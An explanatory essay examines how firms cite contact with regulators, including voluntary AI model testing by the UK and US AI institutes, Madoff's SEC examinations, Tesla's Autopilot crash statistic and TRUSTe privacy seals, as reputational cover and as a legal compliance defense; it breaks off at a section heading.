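# Regulatory engagement as a reputational shield and liability defense for supervised firms

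## How contact with a regulator comes to protect a firm

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI previewed an AI model, GPT-5.6, and announced that it had shown the US government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, a small group of trusted partners would get the model first, according to OpenAI's statement as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

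Regulatory engagement is any working contact between a firm and a regulator, from formal approval and examination to voluntary testing and signed commitments. Firms in supervised industries have publicly cited such contact for decades, and it can protect them in two ways. A firm can use it as a reputational shield, citing it to answer critics, customers or investors, whatever its legal effect. The firm can also raise a compliance defense, arguing in court that it should not be liable because it followed the regulator's rules or had its approval. A statement in a launch announcement may reassure many customers but carry no weight in court.

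### What each form of engagement makes the regulator check

Approval is the most demanding form of contact. In premarket approval, the US Food and Drug Administration's strictest review of a medical device, the maker submits its evidence and the agency must find reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective before anyone may sell it. Even here, agency staff mostly judge a file the company compiled. A license covers a firm, a person or a site. The regulator checks a bank's capital or a nuclear operator's qualifications and procedures, and can later revoke the license, but it does not check every loan or repair.

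A routine examination takes place after a firm is in business. Examiners from a body such as the Securities and Exchange Commission ask an investment firm for records and read some of them. The law lets them inspect the firm but seldom requires them to check anything in particular, and a clean result means that they found no violation in what they read. Scrutiny under a settlement order is narrower still. The firm accepts conditions to close an investigation, often without admitting wrongdoing, and the agency is then concerned with whether the firm meets those conditions. The firm can still present ten years under such an order as ten years of supervision.

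The scope of voluntary testing is whatever the developer and the government agree on. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, invites developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The assessment it describes is a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities. That part of the order does not require anyone to check whether the model gives dangerous medical advice, so a developer that cited the review in answer to a complaint about such advice would be citing a test of cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, and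 that the review might be too short to find the risks.

The details that would settle some of this are secret. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finished its testing framework in August but did not release it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

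A signed commitment does not always oblige the regulator to check anything. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

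### Three audiences

Critics and customers want to know whether the product is safe or the firm honest. They can rarely find out what an official examined, so the mere fact of contact with a regulator can strongly influence them. Bernard Madoff pointed hesitant investors to past government examinations of his firm while he was running an enormous fraud. Officials sometimes encourage firms to use contact this way. In May 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick described what a federal AI testing office could offer. He asked, "Has someone checked out this model?" and then promised that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

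When somebody sues, the judge or jury must decide a much narrower question, usually whether the firm owes that person money for a particular injury. The firm has to fit its dealings with the regulator into a legal doctrine. Under a compliance defense, those dealings may count as evidence that the firm behaved reasonably. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is the stronger doctrine and can end a claim before a jury hears it.

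Lawmakers are the third audience. For them, the claim serves as an argument that the present arrangement is enough, and others besides firms can make it. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposed a new regulatory checkpoint for AI, arguing that a federal office already evaluates leading models before release on a voluntary basis. It also proposed that companies share markedly more capable models a few weeks before release, which would need no new legislation. A legislator weighing that argument has to judge whether voluntary testing would catch the next problem, and past cooperation is only partial evidence that it would.

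### Liability in plain words

In the United States, the law on damages for injuries is mostly state law developed by judges. Under federal regulation, Congress or an agency sets requirements for the whole country, usually before any harm occurs, and officials enforce them with fines or by taking a product off the market. Those penalties do not ordinarily compensate the injured person, so when federal law displaces a state claim, that person may have no other way to get compensation.

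Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of researchers who prompt a powerful model to write a computer worm to test its abilities. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company may be liable if reasonable precautions would have prevented the escape. In such a case, breaking the regulator's rules hurts the company's defense more than following them helps it. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, while compliance is typically "necessary, but not sufficient" to avoid liability, unless a legislature has decided otherwise.

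Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm even if it took every proper care. The traditional examples are storing explosives in a populated area and keeping wild animals. Some of the law on defective products is also strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture that varies from state to state, and they found it unsettled whether courts would class AI systems as products. A government review helps a firm much less under strict liability than in a negligence case, where the central question is whether the firm was careful.

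A failure-to-warn claim is a lawsuit alleging that a product caused harm because its maker did not disclose a danger. A plaintiff can bring one even if the product was made as well as it could be. For some products, a regulator has approved the exact wording of the label, so the maker can argue that it was not free to add to it.

Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost of harm, underlies all of these. The term comes from insurance, where a shopkeeper with full fire cover has less reason to buy sprinklers. Suppose a precaution costs a firm $3 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a firm that would have to pay for the whole accident will buy it. If a legal defense removes 80% of the firm's exposure, the precaution saves it only $2 million, and the firm is $1 million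 better off without it.

Besides damages, the risk of losing customers keeps a firm careful, but a reputational shield weakens that incentive as well if the public accepts an official review as an excuse. Even full liability is an incomplete incentive because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company cannot pay more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does little to prevent harms whose damages would exceed the company's assets.

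### AISI and CAISI

Two government bodies do most of the AI testing that British and American officials and companies refer to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. By the time of its *Fourth progress report* (2024), AISI had tested one advanced model before its release. This kind of evaluation, done before the public can use a model, is called pre-deployment testing.

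Its American counterpart is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Under that name, it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed that it had updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and according to the Associated Press report it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

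Developers work with both bodies voluntarily, and neither body can block a release. AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. According to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's. In the US, NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements, evaluations and guidelines among the center's functions, but no power to block a release.

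British ministers have been moving to change this. In September 2026 they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, as Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, reads it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and sanction those that refuse. On this reading, the clause could cover a developer because a British energy company or data center uses its model. In findings published on November 18, the Commons committee still listed statutory access to models and the power to halt a deployment among the things the UK lacked.

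In the United States, Trump's June order bars reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed either without authority from an existing statute or a new one. Yet ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Both were offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision did not come out of any formal testing process.

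Two weeks later, OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.6, and the government gave its "green light" for a full launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of this administration, concludes that the federal scheme is voluntary in name only. That is a reasonable inference about motive. The events themselves establish that another part of the government can pull a model, that it has done so once, and that every developer now dealing with the testers knows it. A developer's cooperation is therefore weaker evidence that the firm is conscientious than it would have been in 2024. The public also cannot tell what the model had to pass to get a green light, because the framework is unpublished.

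### Why protect a firm at all?

One argument for protecting firms is that regulators have more expertise than juries. Agency scientists can weigh a product's benefits and dangers for everyone who will use it, while a jury sees one injured person, years later, and may know nothing of the people the product helped. A second argument is uniformity, since a firm that sells the same product in fifty states would like one answer about what it must do. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the states to disagree about AI developers' liability for misuse, much as they have disagreed about gun makers' liability. A third argument applies mainly to voluntary schemes. The Congressional Research Service observes that companies that join the federal framework may face more probing questions about how they built a model and what went wrong when testers attacked it. A lawyer who expects those answers to turn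 up in a lawsuit will advise the company to say little, so some legal protection may be needed to get candid answers.

However, regulatory requirements are usually minimum standards, based on what the regulator knows when it sets them, which is often less than the firm knows. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that gap in information and technical skill to be wide in AI, where the technology can also change faster than the rules. They also think an industry can sway a single agency more easily than many separate courts. If compliance ended liability, a firm would have little financial reason to do more than the rule required or to look for dangers the regulator had missed. They would probably choose regulation over damages law if only one could govern advanced AI, but they still advise legislatures to be careful before letting compliance shield a developer from liability.

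Much of this disagreement depends on the form of engagement. The argument from expertise holds only if experts had to examine the danger in question and could have said no. Approval comes closest to meeting that condition, while voluntary testing of AI models did not meet it as of late 2026.

Assessing any firm's claim starts with establishing what the government reviewed and what it found. The legal questions follow, first how much weight a court should give to compliance and supervision, and then when an agency's approval should bar the lawsuit altogether. Another question is whether protection makes firms less careful. Older industries have the longest record on this, so they provide background for asking the same about AI developers that work with AISI and CAISI. The answers bear on how to write a safe harbor, a statutory provision that protects a firm from liability or penalties if it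 meets stated conditions, and on when engagement with the federal government may replace stricter state rules. The final step is to judge how much of this the evidence supports.

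## Checking a public claim of government review

When a firm announces that a regulator has looked at it, the announcement is usually true. How much it is worth depends on details that firms tend to leave out. Seven questions bring them to light:

1. Which product, and which version of it, did the regulator look at? The firm may have changed it since, especially if it is software.
2. Which risks did the regulator look for? An examiner searching for one offense can miss another in the same office.
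3. What access did the reviewers have? They may have read a file, questioned staff or run tests of their own.
4. Who supplied the data, and did anyone compare them with records the firm does not control?
5. What did the reviewers find? A clean result covers only what they checked, and an unfinished review has no result at all.
6. What did the regulator or the firm do about the findings?
7. Does the regulator agree with the firm's description of the review?

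The source of the data deserves the most attention. If the firm supplied all the data, a dishonest firm can pass the review, and an honest firm's mistakes can end up in the regulator's conclusions.

### Bernard Madoff and the SEC

Madoff ran a well-known stockbroking business in New York. He also managed money for wealthy clients and for "feeder" funds, which passed on money from their own investors. The steady gains he reported were fictitious. He was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, and he confessed in December 2008. Prosecutors estimated that his investors lost at least $13 billion and possibly as much as $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*.

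The Inspector General of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) spent eight months investigating why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate that the SEC received six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008, and carried out two investigations and three examinations of Madoff's advisory business in that time. Some of the complaints were very specific. One reached the agency in different versions in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

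In 2004 and 2005, two teams in different SEC offices examined Madoff mainly for front-running, in which a broker trades for himself ahead of his clients' orders, rather than for the fraud he was committing. Neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff told one of the teams. The investigation that followed the 30-point complaint dealt mainly with whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the hedge funds that invested with him made adequate disclosures.

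Examiners could demand records and question Madoff in person, so access was not their main obstacle. They caught him in contradictions, asked him to explain them, and accepted his answers. Both teams obtained lists of his clients, but neither contacted any of them. One team believed it might face legal liability if it called the feeder funds.

The decisive failure was that the SEC, according to Kotz, never verified Madoff's trading through an independent third party. In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps a central record of securities holdings, but got them from Madoff instead. In December 2003, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data but never sent it, saying that reviewing the answer would take too long. In the later investigation, staff asked that body whether Madoff held options on a particular date, learned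 that he held none, and took no further steps. Madoff "was astonished" that nobody followed up after investigators asked for his Depository Trust account number, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley.

Consultants hired by the Inspector General then made the comparison that the examiners had not, and their results appear in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). They added up the shares of 14 large American stocks that Madoff's paperwork showed him holding for a single feeder fund on January 26, 2005. The total was 35,682,300 shares. The Depository Trust Company's records for his firm showed 90,200, or about one share for every 400 claimed. The consultants had the advantage of knowing what to look for, but the SEC could have requested the same records in 2005, and its examiners already had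 client statements in their files to compare with them.

The 2004 examination never formally ended, because managers moved the staff to another priority. The 2005 team closed its work with questions still open. It was accurate to say that the SEC had found no evidence of fraud, but nobody had properly looked for Madoff's. Madoff had to register as an adviser in 2006, but the SEC's investment adviser unit did not examine him afterward.

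Kotz found that Madoff volunteered to potential investors that the SEC had examined his operations, and cited the examinations when someone hesitated. He was using them as a reputational shield against the people most likely to catch him, investors who were checking him out. Kotz did not estimate how many people this persuaded or how much they invested, so the size of the effect is unknown. Several private companies with no power to compel records studied the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

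An investor in 2007 could not have checked Madoff's claim of government review by asking the SEC, which keeps examination findings confidential. The investor could have asked Madoff who had confirmed that the trades took place, which no regulator had done.

### Tesla and the 40% figure

Tesla was quoting a sentence the regulator had published. Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, controls a car's speed and steering but requires the driver to pay attention throughout. Its steering component, Autosteer, keeps the car centered in its lane. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in Florida when his car hit a truck crossing the highway, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation.

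NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation in January 2017. The agency reported in its *ODI Resume* (2017) that it had identified no defect, and that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed. In a short passage on crash rates, it wrote that the rate for Tesla vehicles "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". The mileage and crash data came from Tesla. The agency counted only crashes in which an airbag inflated, and it noted in a footnote that the rates covered all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was in use.

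Tesla praised the "thoroughness" of the report, according to Carrier Management (2017). On March 23, 2018, another driver died in California while using Autopilot. Four days later, Tesla told the public that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by 40%, according to Fortune's (2018) timeline.

Tesla referred to crashes in general and to Autopilot, where the agency had referred to crashes with an inflated airbag and to Autosteer. Most important, Tesla claimed that the system caused the fall in crashes, while the agency had reported only that the fall came after installation. In *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2018) calculated that if drivers used Autopilot for half their miles, it would have to cut crashes by 80% while it was on to produce a 40% fall overall. But about 20% of vehicles in reported crashes are hit from behind, which Autopilot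 can rarely prevent, so it would have had to prevent nearly all other crashes. Smith also pointed out that Tesla had added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings about six months before Autopilot, which could explain part of any improvement.

On May 2, 2018, NHTSA contradicted the company, stating that it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" and had not evaluated whether Autosteer was engaged (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency described the calculation as a "cursory comparison" meant to check whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, which might have justified further investigation. Such a check can find no cause for concern without showing that the technology has any benefit.

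NHTSA shares the blame. It wrote the sentence, put the main qualification in a footnote, published no crash or mileage totals, and took more than 15 months to correct Tesla's reading. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, requested the underlying data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency refused, saying disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The firm sued, and the government handed over the data in November 2018, 677 days after the 40% claim first appeared.

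Quality Control Systems Corp. published the results in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, so leaving out miles makes the rate look higher. For many cars, Tesla had not reported the mileage at which Autosteer was installed, and NHTSA had counted the missing miles as zero. The firm sorted the 43,781 vehicles by how much was known about each. The table leaves out 135 vehicles with other gaps in their records, but the totals include them.

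| Mileage information | Vehicles | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Installation somewhere between two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Treated as having Autosteer from the start | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
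| All vehicles | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The totals reproduce the agency's result, a 39% fall from 1.33 airbag crashes per million miles before installation to 0.81 after. However, 18 of the 86 earlier crashes belong to two groups with no recorded miles before installation. Without those groups, the rates are 1.05 and 0.94, a fall of 11%. Even that fall depends on leaving out about 59 million miles that the 8,881 cars in the second row drove between the two readings, none of which NHTSA counted. Nobody knows how many of those miles came before installation, but splitting them evenly between before and after would turn the fall into a rise of about 4%.

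For the 5,714 cars with complete information, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. But the data NHTSA used cannot show whether Autosteer raised or lowered the crash rate. Quality Control Systems Corp. said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy, and its own statistical model gave the odd result that cars driven farther were less likely to have a crash that deployed an airbag. The firm also cited insurance research in which cars with Autopilot enabled had 13% fewer collision claims but no significant change in injury or property-damage claims.

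Tesla objected that the firm had excluded all but 5,714 of the vehicles, then quoted the "almost 40 percent" sentence again, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. The complaint about the small sample is reasonable, but the firm also analyzed the other vehicles and found the missing miles there. By then, NHTSA had publicly disowned Tesla's use of the sentence. Smith, in Insurance Journal (2019), blamed an overworked agency for "a back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone had intended.

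It also matters which version of Autopilot the data covered. The crash data ended in July 2016, and in October Tesla announced substantial changes to the hardware Autopilot relies on. Tesla's 2018 claim did specify the "first iteration" of the system, and the company cited its own internal data for the later updates. In June 2022, NHTSA expanded a later investigation into whether Autopilot weakened drivers' supervision of the car, adding more crash data and its own vehicle evaluations.

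### Which firms want a seal

The SEC examined Madoff because of complaints, and NHTSA investigated Tesla because of a death. Other reviews happen because the firm asks for them, and the firms that ask may not be typical. Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract the people its provider least wants. Annuities, for example, pay an income for life, so they appeal most to people who expect to live long. A seal of approval can have the same effect, because it adds little for a firm that customers already trust but may add a great deal for a doubtful one. If the seal is also easy to get, doubtful firms will be overrepresented among those that display it.

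Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on the privacy seals that websites bought in the 2000s. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe, a private organization that certified sites for a fee. Edelman began with a condition from probability theory. A seal should raise a customer's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

A seal is evidence that a site is good only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it. The number of good sites with the seal does not matter if bad sites get it at a higher rate.

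To find out which sites were bad, Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* covers more than 500,000 popular sites, and 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings. The columnist Brian Livingston reports that 2.5% of all 515,000 sites were bad, compared with 5.4% of the 874 with the seal. From those figures, about one bad site in 270 had a TRUSTe seal, compared with one good site in 610. Bad sites were therefore more likely to have the seal, so a customer who saw it should have become more suspicious, but only slightly, since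 almost 95% of the certified sites passed. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it is less likely to have come from comparing shops with simple web pages.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy, and that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named had never been certified and was on TRUSTe's customer list by mistake. The privacy objection has some force, because TRUSTe checked whether a site followed its own privacy policy, and a site can send hundreds of emails a week without breaking a policy that allows it. But people who saw the seal probably did not draw that distinction, and the seal's commercial value depended on what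 they believed.

TRUSTe's enforcement record also supports Edelman's explanation. He reported only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe had concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Its income came from the sites it certified, so stricter standards would have driven customers away. A rival program, BBBOnline, looked into applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 284 sites (1.1%) were bad, according to Datamation. That is a small number to rely on, since only about seven would have been bad at the overall average rate. The study also doesn't show whether bad sites sought the seal or sites became careless once they had it, which would be moral hazard.

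Most differences between a government review and a private seal favor the government review. An agency can demand records and punish lies. Some agencies collect fees from the firms they oversee, but a firm that dislikes the result usually cannot switch to a more lenient agency. Mandatory review also removes adverse selection. If every bank must be examined, good and bad banks alike can say that examiners visited, so customers can't use that claim to tell them apart.

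Under Edelman's condition, "the SEC has examined us" can be bad news if complaints or accidents prompt the reviews, because firms under suspicion are then more likely to have been reviewed. An investor who had known why the SEC kept coming back to Madoff would have taken the visits as a warning.

Voluntary government programs, including the AI testing that developers cite, resemble private seals most closely. Adverse selection is not inevitable, because a demanding review can deter weak firms and attract strong ones. Whether it does depends on how hard the review is to pass and whether anyone learns of a failure. Officials can misjudge this too. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals, including TRUSTe's, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

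### What the law lets a firm say

When a company offers shares to the public in the United States, SEC staff may review its registration statement, which describes the business and its risks. They check whether it discloses what the law requires, not whether the shares are a good investment. Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933 and section 26 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 therefore make it illegal to tell a prospective buyer that the SEC's action, or its failure to act, means it has approved a security or found a filing accurate. "Failure to act" covers the argument that the agency saw the document and raised no objection. A prospectus must also warn on its cover that the SEC has not approved the securities and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, nonetheless relied on the SEC's review of its registration statement when the agency later sued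 it.

Section 208 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids a registered investment adviser from stating or implying that any federal agency has approved the adviser or judged the adviser's abilities. The adviser may truthfully mention being registered, as long as it does not misrepresent what registration means. A comparable rule applies to medical devices. Many reach the market because the Food and Drug Administration finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which is a lighter check than premarket approval. A maker that uses this clearance to create an impression of official approval has misbranded the device.

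These bans prevent a firm from presenting a review as an endorsement. They do much less against a true statement from which listeners draw the wrong conclusion themselves. Madoff could truthfully say that the SEC had examined him. The ban on registered advisers did not apply to him until he registered in 2006, although the 1934 act could have covered an outright claim that the SEC had approved his trades. None of these provisions governs what a carmaker says about a crash statistic. Anyone challenging Tesla's version would have had to use general law on misleading statements, and would have needed data that NHTSA was withholding.

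Bank regulators, by contrast, keep their ratings secret. Federal examiners rate a bank from 1 (the best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, a system known by the initials CAMELS. The banking agencies have long treated the ratings and examination reports as their own property, and a bank may not disclose them without permission except to a limited group, such as its directors and staff. In 2005 the agencies reminded banks that this rule applied even when an insurer asked for the rating before selling liability cover for directors.

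Keeping ratings secret stops a bank rated 1 from advertising its rating. It also protects a bank rated 4 from a run that might destroy it when it could have recovered. And it encourages bankers to be candid with examiners.

People who deal with a bank know that examiners have visited but cannot learn what the examiners found, so a bank with serious problems looks as well supervised as any other. The Federal Reserve published its confidential assessments of Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank failed in March 2023. They showed that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses well before the run. Secrecy also hides poor supervision, because outsiders cannot compare what examiners wrote with what happened later.

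The rule prevents the public from seeing a bank's rating and the bank from quoting it. Madoff and Tesla were free to quote reviews whose basis outsiders could not inspect, which is worse for anyone trying to judge a claim. An agency could fix much of this without publishing ratings or trade secrets. Whenever a firm publicly cites a review, the agency could state what the review covered, who supplied the data and whether it agrees with the firm's account. NHTSA eventually did so for Tesla in a few sentences.

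## Weighing compliance and supervision in a lawsuit

In most of the United States, a firm that followed every safety rule can still lose a lawsuit. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of state law that many courts follow, sets out the usual position. Under section 4(a), a product that does not comply with a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses. Under section 4(b), the jury may consider compliance as evidence but can still find the product defective.

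Courts give more weight to a firm's breach of a safety rule than to its compliance because they treat these rules as minimum standards. The US Supreme Court took that view in Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives (1892), when it allowed a jury to expect more care from a railroad at a street crossing than the law specifically required.

A fire that killed sixteen people at a Nashville nursing home in September 2003 illustrates how much legal risk a firm can face even when it follows the rules. The rules did not require sprinklers in that type of building, and state inspectors had found the home in compliance with the fire code months before. Thirty-two victims sued, arguing that the home was negligent not to have sprinklers, and the owner settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of more litigation. *Providing a Safe Harbor for Those Who Play by the Rules* (2008), written by Ausness, Barfield and colleagues,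 a law professor and four lawyers in private practice, uses the case to argue that good-faith compliance gives businesses almost no protection.

Some legislatures have given compliance more weight. In *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense*, Ausness (1996) listed five states, including Colorado and Tennessee, where compliance created a presumption that the product was not defective. The injured person had to overcome it with evidence. Five states also barred punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, against makers of drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A maker lost that protection if it had knowingly withheld or misrepresented important information.

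By contrast, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court in December 2023 upheld a ruling that kept evidence of compliance from the jury in a strict liability case about a product's design. The lower courts had reasoned that compliance shows care, and that a firm's care is irrelevant under strict liability. Justice Mundy (2023) announced the judgment in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, but a majority of the court did not join the opinion. Faegre Drinker's commentary *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* counts only one other state with such a ban. Wittlin, in *Evidence of Compliance*, complains that courts often fail to explain how compliance does or does not bear on a defect. Excluding the evidence seems hard to justify when the legal test for a defect weighs a design's risks against its benefits, because the judgment of an agency that weighed the same things is relevant however careful the firm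 was.

### The case for a stronger defense

Ausness made the familiar arguments about expertise and uniformity, but he also relied heavily on cost. He cited a RAND Corporation study from the mid-1980s which found that injured people received $14 billion to $16 billion a year through lawsuits, while running the system cost $16 billion to $19 billion. He extrapolated that running it cost $20 billion to $25 billion by the mid-1990s, compared with about $4 billion for federal regulation of product safety.

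The comparison is weaker than it looks. Ausness acknowledged in a footnote that much of the larger figure came from car accidents, falls, medical malpractice and other matters that federal agencies do not directly regulate. About half of the smaller figure was his guess at firms' compliance spending. The country would pay for the agencies with or without a stronger defense, so the defense could save only part of what is spent on lawsuits about regulated products.

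Even that saving is uncertain. In *Statutory Compliance and Tort Liability* (1997), Green examined prescription drugs, where the argument for deferring to a regulator is strongest. He warned that deciding whether a company had complied with the FDA's requirements could itself be long and complicated. The parties might argue about the company's filings instead of whether the drug was safe enough, or they might argue about both.

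Ausness proposed a federal statute that would give sellers two defenses against liability for a product's design, formula or labeling. The first would require the seller to prove, on the balance of the evidence, that the product met a mandatory federal standard governing the risk that caused the harm. The second would apply if a federal agency had approved the product for sale after fully considering its risks and benefits. The injured person could defeat either defense with clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden, that the agency's standards or procedures were "grossly inadequate". A maker that had withheld or misrepresented required information relevant to the injury, before or after the agency's decision, would lose the protection of an approval. Neither defense would cover manufacturing flaws, such as a badly welded part.

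Ausness accepted that accidents would probably increase somewhat if firms had less reason to exceed the standard, and he set out the relationship in a simple equation:

A = B − (C + D)

A is the present cost of accidents, and B is what accidents would cost if no law controlled product safety. C is the saving from regulation, and D is the further saving from the threat of lawsuits. If a stronger defense reduces D by $1 billion and nothing else changes, the cost of accidents rises by $1 billion.

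Critics argued that D must be large because federal standards are often poor. A former flammability standard for fabrics was reputedly so lax that toilet tissue could pass, and a critic of the FDA had collected eleven cases of dangerous drugs that the agency licensed. Ausness replied that a list of failures cannot show that most standards are bad, or that juries would set better ones. He also doubted that lawsuits deter much, because the law is often too vague for a manufacturer to know how safe its product must be. Both replies are fair, but they show only that nobody knew the size of D, not that it is small enough to give up.

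### Rabin's reasons for caution

Robert Rabin of Stanford Law School helped lead a 1991 study for the American Law Institute that favored treating some regulatory requirements as authoritative, particularly for prescription drugs, according to *FDA Regulatory Requirements as Tort Standards* (Merrill, 2004). The argument depended on the agency having had all the evidence about the product's risks that later became available in the lawsuit.

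Rabin and Picard (2019), in *Reassessing the Regulation of High-Risk Medical Device Cases*, examined how well the FDA's premarket approval of devices lives up to its reputation. They cite a review of 123 studies behind the approval of 78 heart and blood-vessel devices. Only 27% of the studies assigned patients to treatments at random, and only 14% were blinded, meaning they concealed who received which treatment. The agency approved 65% of the devices based on a single study. Another review, of 28 devices approved in 2010 and 2011, found that industry had paid for every study done before approval. The main studies generally enrolled fewer than 300 patients and often followed them for no more than a year.

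Companies also told the FDA and doctors different things. Researchers looked for published versions of 177 studies submitted for 106 devices. They found them for only 49% of the studies, and many of those differed substantially from the submission in the patients they covered, the main outcomes or the results. These findings make it harder to assume that the agency's file was complete, though they don't prove that anyone deceived it.

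Ausness's statute would not solve these problems. A maker that honestly reported a small, short study would keep its protection, because such a study is not fraud. To defeat the defense, a patient would then need clear and convincing proof that the FDA's procedures in that approval were grossly inadequate. A maker that discovered a new danger and reported it as required would remain protected even if neither it nor the agency warned anyone for years. The part of the statute that covers ordinary safety standards has no exception for a firm that misled the agency writing the standard.

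Rabin and Picard expect lawsuits to play a limited, complementary role and think that reform at the FDA would do more for patients, partly because the Supreme Court had already barred most suits over these devices in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008). But their evidence undermines any rule that gives every approval the same weight in court. Ausness is right that some agency decisions deserve more respect than juries now have to give them, and judges need a way to identify those decisions.

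### What a court should ask

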